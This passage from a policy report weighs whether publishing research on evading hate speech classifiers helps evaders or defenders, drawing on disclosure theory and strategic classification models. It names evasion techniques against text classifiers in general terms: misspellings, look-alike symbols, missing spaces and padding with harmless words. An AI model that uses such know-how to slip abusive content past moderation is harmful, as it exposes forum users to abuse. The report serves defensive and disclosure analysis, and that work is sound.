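Defenders benefit only if a repair exists and is easy to distribute. Software makers can often fix a flaw within weeks and send the fix to every user automatically. Locks are much harder to repair. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, and the only complete fix was to replace the whole system. Hate speech classifiers have weaknesses of both kinds. A program that converts look-alike symbols back to letters works much like a software patch, but no comparable fix exists for hostility phrased as a polite argument.

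Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that in a significant fraction of cases, publishing AI research that could be misused will harm security more than it helps. They leave out other benefits of publication, such as scientific progress and public scrutiny of companies, which could still justify publishing a paper that helps evaders somewhat.

### Who gains most, and what language models change

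According to Shevlane and Dafoe, people of middling skill gain most from a publication. Experts could have found the method themselves, and novices can't apply it. One way to express this is to let A be the share of people at a given skill level who could use the publication, and D the share who would have had the knowledge anyway. Anyone who could discover a method could also use it, so the publication adds

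gain = A − D

The numbers below are invented.

| Skill | A | D | Gain | A with a language model | D with a language model | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 10% | 5% | 5 points | 70% | 30% | 40 points |
| Middling | 80% | 20% | 60 points | 95% | 60% | 35 points |
| Expert | 100% | 90% | 10 points | 100% | 95% | 5 points |

The form of publication also matters. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that publishing code mainly helps less capable people, since experts can rebuild a program from its description. Novices can now get much of the same help from a language model that reads a paper and writes the program. PentesterLab (2026), a security training company, writes that working out a software flaw from its published fix used to require time, skill and motivation, but increasingly takes only curiosity, a public repository and a language model. This is a practitioner's impression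 of software flaws, not text classifiers.

In the table, language models shift the largest gain from people of moderate skill to novices. The actual shift could be smaller, because language models also help people who have never seen the paper, as the rewriting experiments by Sultana's team suggest. If D rises as fast as A, publication matters no more than before. No study covered here has measured either number for evasion research.

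Withholding code probably achieves less in 2026 than it did when the Aalto team tried it in 2018, because an evader can now ask a language model to write the code from the paper's description. A volunteer moderator can ask for the repair a paper describes in the same way, but still has to hear about the paper, test the repair on the forum's own posts and keep it running, whereas an evader needs only one version that works.

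### The cases side by side

| What someone disclosed | Who could use it | What defenders repaired | How fast | At what cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection method and data: Davidson's tweets and features | People who can train a model | Nothing directly, but other teams tested classifiers on the data | From the following year | Labelling errors spread with the data |
| Attack examples: nine altered sentences for Perspective | Anyone who could copy a spelling | Most of the nine, and probably some similar misspellings | About a year | Some harmless sentences scored high |
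| Attack description: the Aalto team's six changes | Programmers | Most misspellings in the laboratory; Jigsaw later tested a byte-level model on disguised text | Over three years at Jigsaw, and not for the main English service at first | More computing |
| Attack code on application: HateBench | Approved applicants, and programmers who rebuild it | Nothing that outsiders can confirm | Unknown | Unknown |
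| Open attack code: Kahu and Ahuja's programs and symbol table | Anyone who can run a program | The students proposed repairs but tested none | No repair recorded | Each operator has to install a conversion step |
| Evasive training texts: Vidgen's four rounds | People looking for examples or training a surrogate | About half of the model's errors | Twelve weeks of annotation | Wages, and people who had to read and write abuse |
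| Word list: Hatebase | Anyone, especially newcomers | Operators can block a listed word | As soon as they install the list | Many false positives |
| Named examples: a watchdog's report on TikTok hashtags | Anyone | One video and two hashtags | Two days | Other misspellings stayed active |
| Open scoring: Perspective | Anyone with a browser | Jigsaw could retrain the model for all its clients | No public schedule | Outsiders could not tell what had changed |

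Repairs came fastest when a publication named exact examples and one company controlled the system. These repairs were also narrow, and other disguises kept working. None of these cases shows a company repairing a published weakness in how its classifier handles meaning.

Publishing a detection method seems to help defenders more than evaders, because developers can build on it immediately and most people who post abuse can't do much with a list of features. The advantage shifts towards evaders when researchers also release the trained model, because evaders can practise on it in private and, as Rusert's team found, use the results against other classifiers.

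Whether an attack paper helps evaders more than defenders depends largely on how specific it is. The general finding that added spaces confuse a word-based model gives every developer something to test. A list of disguises that work on a named service mostly helps evaders, and researchers could send it to the company privately. Publishing code can also help evaders, but it lets other researchers find mistakes, as Becker's team did with HateBench. Researchers can still do this if the code is available only on application.

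Published word lists are most informative to people who don't already know the words, including both moderators and newcomers to an extremist forum. Defenders probably gain more at first, but their advantage fades as experienced users replace the listed words. False positives also harm people who use those words innocently.

An open scoring service may help evaders more than any paper, because they can test whether a particular post will pass without reading anything first. But the operator can also learn from these tests by using the disguises people try as training data for the next model.

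### Why secrecy is a weak defence

In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy learns everything about it except the key. Computer security experts have a similar slogan, "no security through obscurity". *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (Swire, 2001) explains why the slogan suits computers better than forts. A pit covered with leaves may catch the first intruder, but the others see what happened, walk round it and tell their friends. Secrecy therefore works poorly when attackers can easily try many times and share what they learn.

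Keeping a paper secret does not stop people who post abuse from evading hate speech classifiers, but it does keep the information from moderators, small developers and researchers who might have found a fix.

Outsiders also notice problems that a company has little reason to publicise, such as dialect bias. A company may keep secrets for commercial reasons as well as for security, and *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons* treats the two motives separately. Swire argues that companies with monopoly power tend to hide more than is good for society.

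Swire's 2004 article, summarised in Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, sorts disclosures by how much they help attackers and how much they help defenders. Swire does not recommend openness in every case. The hate speech examples in the table are this report's additions.

| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| Helps attackers little | Public domain: the fact that misspellings fool word lists | Open source: a general test set such as HateCheck |
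| Helps attackers a lot | Military: a platform's exact thresholds | Information sharing: a tested attack on a live service |

Classifying a disclosure correctly requires knowing how much attackers learn from it. In a comment on Swire's draft, the Shostack + Friends Blog argues that this is harder to estimate than Swire allows, and that underestimating it leads to bad decisions. Open-source advocates often assume that attackers already know every weakness. The evidence on hate speech supports this assumption for simple misspellings, but not for weaknesses found by automated search.

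Kerckhoffs's principle is also hard to apply to a classifier. A cipher's key is random, and its owner can replace it without changing how the cipher works. A classifier has no equivalent, because its answers have to follow the meaning of the text, and anyone who collects enough of those answers can train a copy. Certified robustness is the closest equivalent, but it would probably help little with short posts.

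Some secrecy survives repeated attempts. Swire contrasts the pit with a hidden camera, which intruders can pass many times without noticing. A classifier that removes a post immediately works like the pit, because the writer learns that something in the text was wrong. One that quietly sends the post to a moderator, or looks for bursts of similar posts from one account, is closer to the camera. But hidden enforcement leaves people unable to appeal if the platform limits their posts by mistake.

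### Why openness may not produce a repair

One argument for restraint is that social habits are harder to patch than software. Shevlane and Dafoe describe criminals who used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. The trick worked because people recognise each other by voice, a useful habit that no update could remove. Language is open to abuse in the same way, because people joke, quote, misspell and invent words, and abusers hide among them. A stricter classifier therefore also flags some users who had no part in the publication or the abuse.

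Large platforms may not need public papers. Shevlane and Dafoe note that companies such as Facebook employ many AI researchers and are often the most likely to discover a weakness independently. These companies can also study removed posts, appeals and accounts that outsiders never see. If so, the defenders with the most users learn the least from a paper, while evaders with no research staff get the findings without doing the research.

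This argument is strong for disguises that appear often in a platform's own data. But a company that could find a weakness won't necessarily look for it or repair it. Jigsaw had far more data than the Aalto team, yet it cited the Aalto paper when explaining its own tests on disguised text, and it was slow to make Perspective handle missing spaces. Platforms may have found and repaired many other weaknesses privately, but outsiders can't count them.

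### Which rules people can game once they know them

Research on strategic classification studies people who change their behaviour or data to get a better decision. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, model this as a game. A "jury" publishes a classifier f, which accepts or rejects people. A "contestant" with features x can change them to y at a cost c(x, y). Acceptance is worth 1 and rejection −1, so the contestant chooses

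Δ(x) = the y that maximises f(y) − c(x, y)

Moving from rejection to acceptance is worth 2, so the contestant makes the change only if it costs less than that.

For someone posting abuse, the main drawback of evading a classifier is that it weakens the message. Suppose that readers and the classifier both rate a post's hostility from 0 to 10 (an invented scale), and that a writer will tone a post down by at most 2 points to avoid being flagged. A platform that wants to catch every post that started at 6 or higher should then flag everything at 4 or higher. A writer at 6 would have to tone the post down by more than 2 points to avoid being flagged, so they won't bother. A writer at 5 can avoid it by dropping just over 1 point, but the platform never meant to catch that post. However, a person who posts at 5 without knowing about the lower threshold will be wrongly flagged.

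When costs have a simple form like this one, the method from Hardt's team can get arbitrarily close to the best possible classifier, given enough examples. For costs in general, finding even a nearly optimal classifier is NP-hard, so no known fast method solves every case. On review spam from a Brazilian social network, the team's method beat a standard classifier even when there was little gaming and the cost estimates were rough.

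The example no longer holds when people obfuscate words, because doing so takes almost no effort. Changing one letter can lower a post's score to 0 in a word-based model even though readers would still rate it 6. No threshold solves this, so the developer has to make the score independent of spelling.

*Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2019) argues that companies and governments exaggerate the danger of gaming. People can game a rule only if it relies on a loose proxy for what the decision-maker cares about, they can change that proxy easily enough, and they know roughly how the algorithm combines its features. The paper mostly discusses decisions such as loans and parole, where much of the data comes from records that applicants can't edit. The writer of a post controls every character, so one of the paper's main reasons for optimism doesn't apply. Complexity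 is also less of an obstacle when a program can search for the right combination of changes.

Their test is still useful for separating the parts of a moderation system.

| What the decision depends on | What it costs the writer to change | What disclosure adds for an evader |
|---|---|---|
| Exact spelling | Almost nothing | Little, because people already guess it |
| Harmless words around the insult | Little for a few words, more if they bury the message | Which words lower the score |
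| Hostile meaning | A lot, since the post may no longer serve its purpose | Little |
| Age and record of the account | Time, or the trouble of getting another account | Which behaviour counts |
| The written rule | The writer can't change it | Where the limit lies |
| The threshold | The writer can't change it | How far the score has to fall |

By this test, a platform can publish its rules, the origin of its training data and its overall error rates at fairly low risk. Publishing exact thresholds, feature weights and examples that currently get through is much riskier. Cofone and Strandburg favour this kind of partial disclosure, and they mention in a footnote that Reddit published its code but kept secret a small part that protects its voting system from spam programs.

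They also point out that a strategic change can be an improvement. If someone learns that a rule forbids comparing people to animals and removes the comparison, the post may really be less hateful. They warn that a company can use the threat of gaming as an excuse to hide bias or careless work.

Some theorists go further and show that secrecy can make decisions less accurate. Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, define the price of opacity as

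price of opacity = error when people have to guess the rule − error when they know it

A firm that designs its classifier to withstand gaming predicts how people will respond to it. If the firm hides the rule, people respond to their own guesses about it, and the prediction fails. Small errors in those guesses can affect many decisions, because people tend to change just enough to cross the line they expect. Secrecy made the classifier much less accurate in some experiments, including tests on loan data, but it can also help the firm by making the classifier more accurate.

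Keeping the rule secret may often reduce a hate speech classifier's errors. In the model by Ghalme's team, loan applicants who guess the rule wrongly are rejected when they would have passed under an open rule. The bank has made a mistake if those applicants are creditworthy, but a platform that still catches an insult because the abuser guessed wrongly has made the right decision. The argument for openness applies much better to people who disguise innocent words, such as sex educators, who could stop guessing if they knew the rule.

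Shao, Xie and Yang (2025), in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, reach a similar result for a long series of decisions. In their model, people respond to a weighted average of past classifiers, where each classifier has γ times the weight of the next. In the worst case, hiding the current classifier multiplies the number of mistakes by about 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 if γ is 0.9. In other cases, the multiplier is the number of different starting points that people can disguise as the same thing. However, the decision-maker learns the correct answer after every decision, while a platform may never find out about a hateful post it missed. The model also assumes that a perfect classifier exists.

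### One company or thousands of forums

Swire draws a different lesson from scattered defenders than Shevlane and Dafoe do. According to Cybersecurity Wiki's summary, Swire holds that disclosure helps defenders more when there are many of them and nobody can warn them privately or order them to install a fix. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that disclosure helps defenders less when many people must act separately. Small forums fit both descriptions, because a public announcement may be the only way their operators learn about a weakness, but many of them will do nothing about it.

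When a classifier runs as a central service, a private warning to its operator can give defenders most of the benefit of publication. A single improvement to Perspective could reach every publisher that used the model, without their having to install anything. Researchers could have sent Jigsaw their working examples, waited for a repair and then published the general finding. Outsiders could still have used the later paper to check the repair and test other classifiers.

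Perspective's closure will leave many forums responsible for their own protection. In *Discourse Google Perspective API*, a support thread for the forum software Discourse, operators told each other that the service was ending. One had noticed while switching it off, and another had no other tool for detecting toxic posts. Discourse was also contacting customers directly. News of a weakness in a free model would probably spread less reliably, because nothing stops working when the model misses a disguised post.

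Some people in the thread recommended general language models as a replacement. If forums use one through a company's online service, the company can again fix it for all of them, but a new way of disguising hate speech might also work on all of them.

Researchers can make publication more useful to small forums by releasing a fix along with the weakness. Shevlane and Dafoe suggest putting extra effort into defensive tools and publishing those rather than the attack. Kahu and Ahuja, for example, could have turned their table of look-alike characters into a ready-made filter and kept the disguising program private. An evader could still have worked backwards from the filter, but forum operators could have installed it the day the paper appeared.
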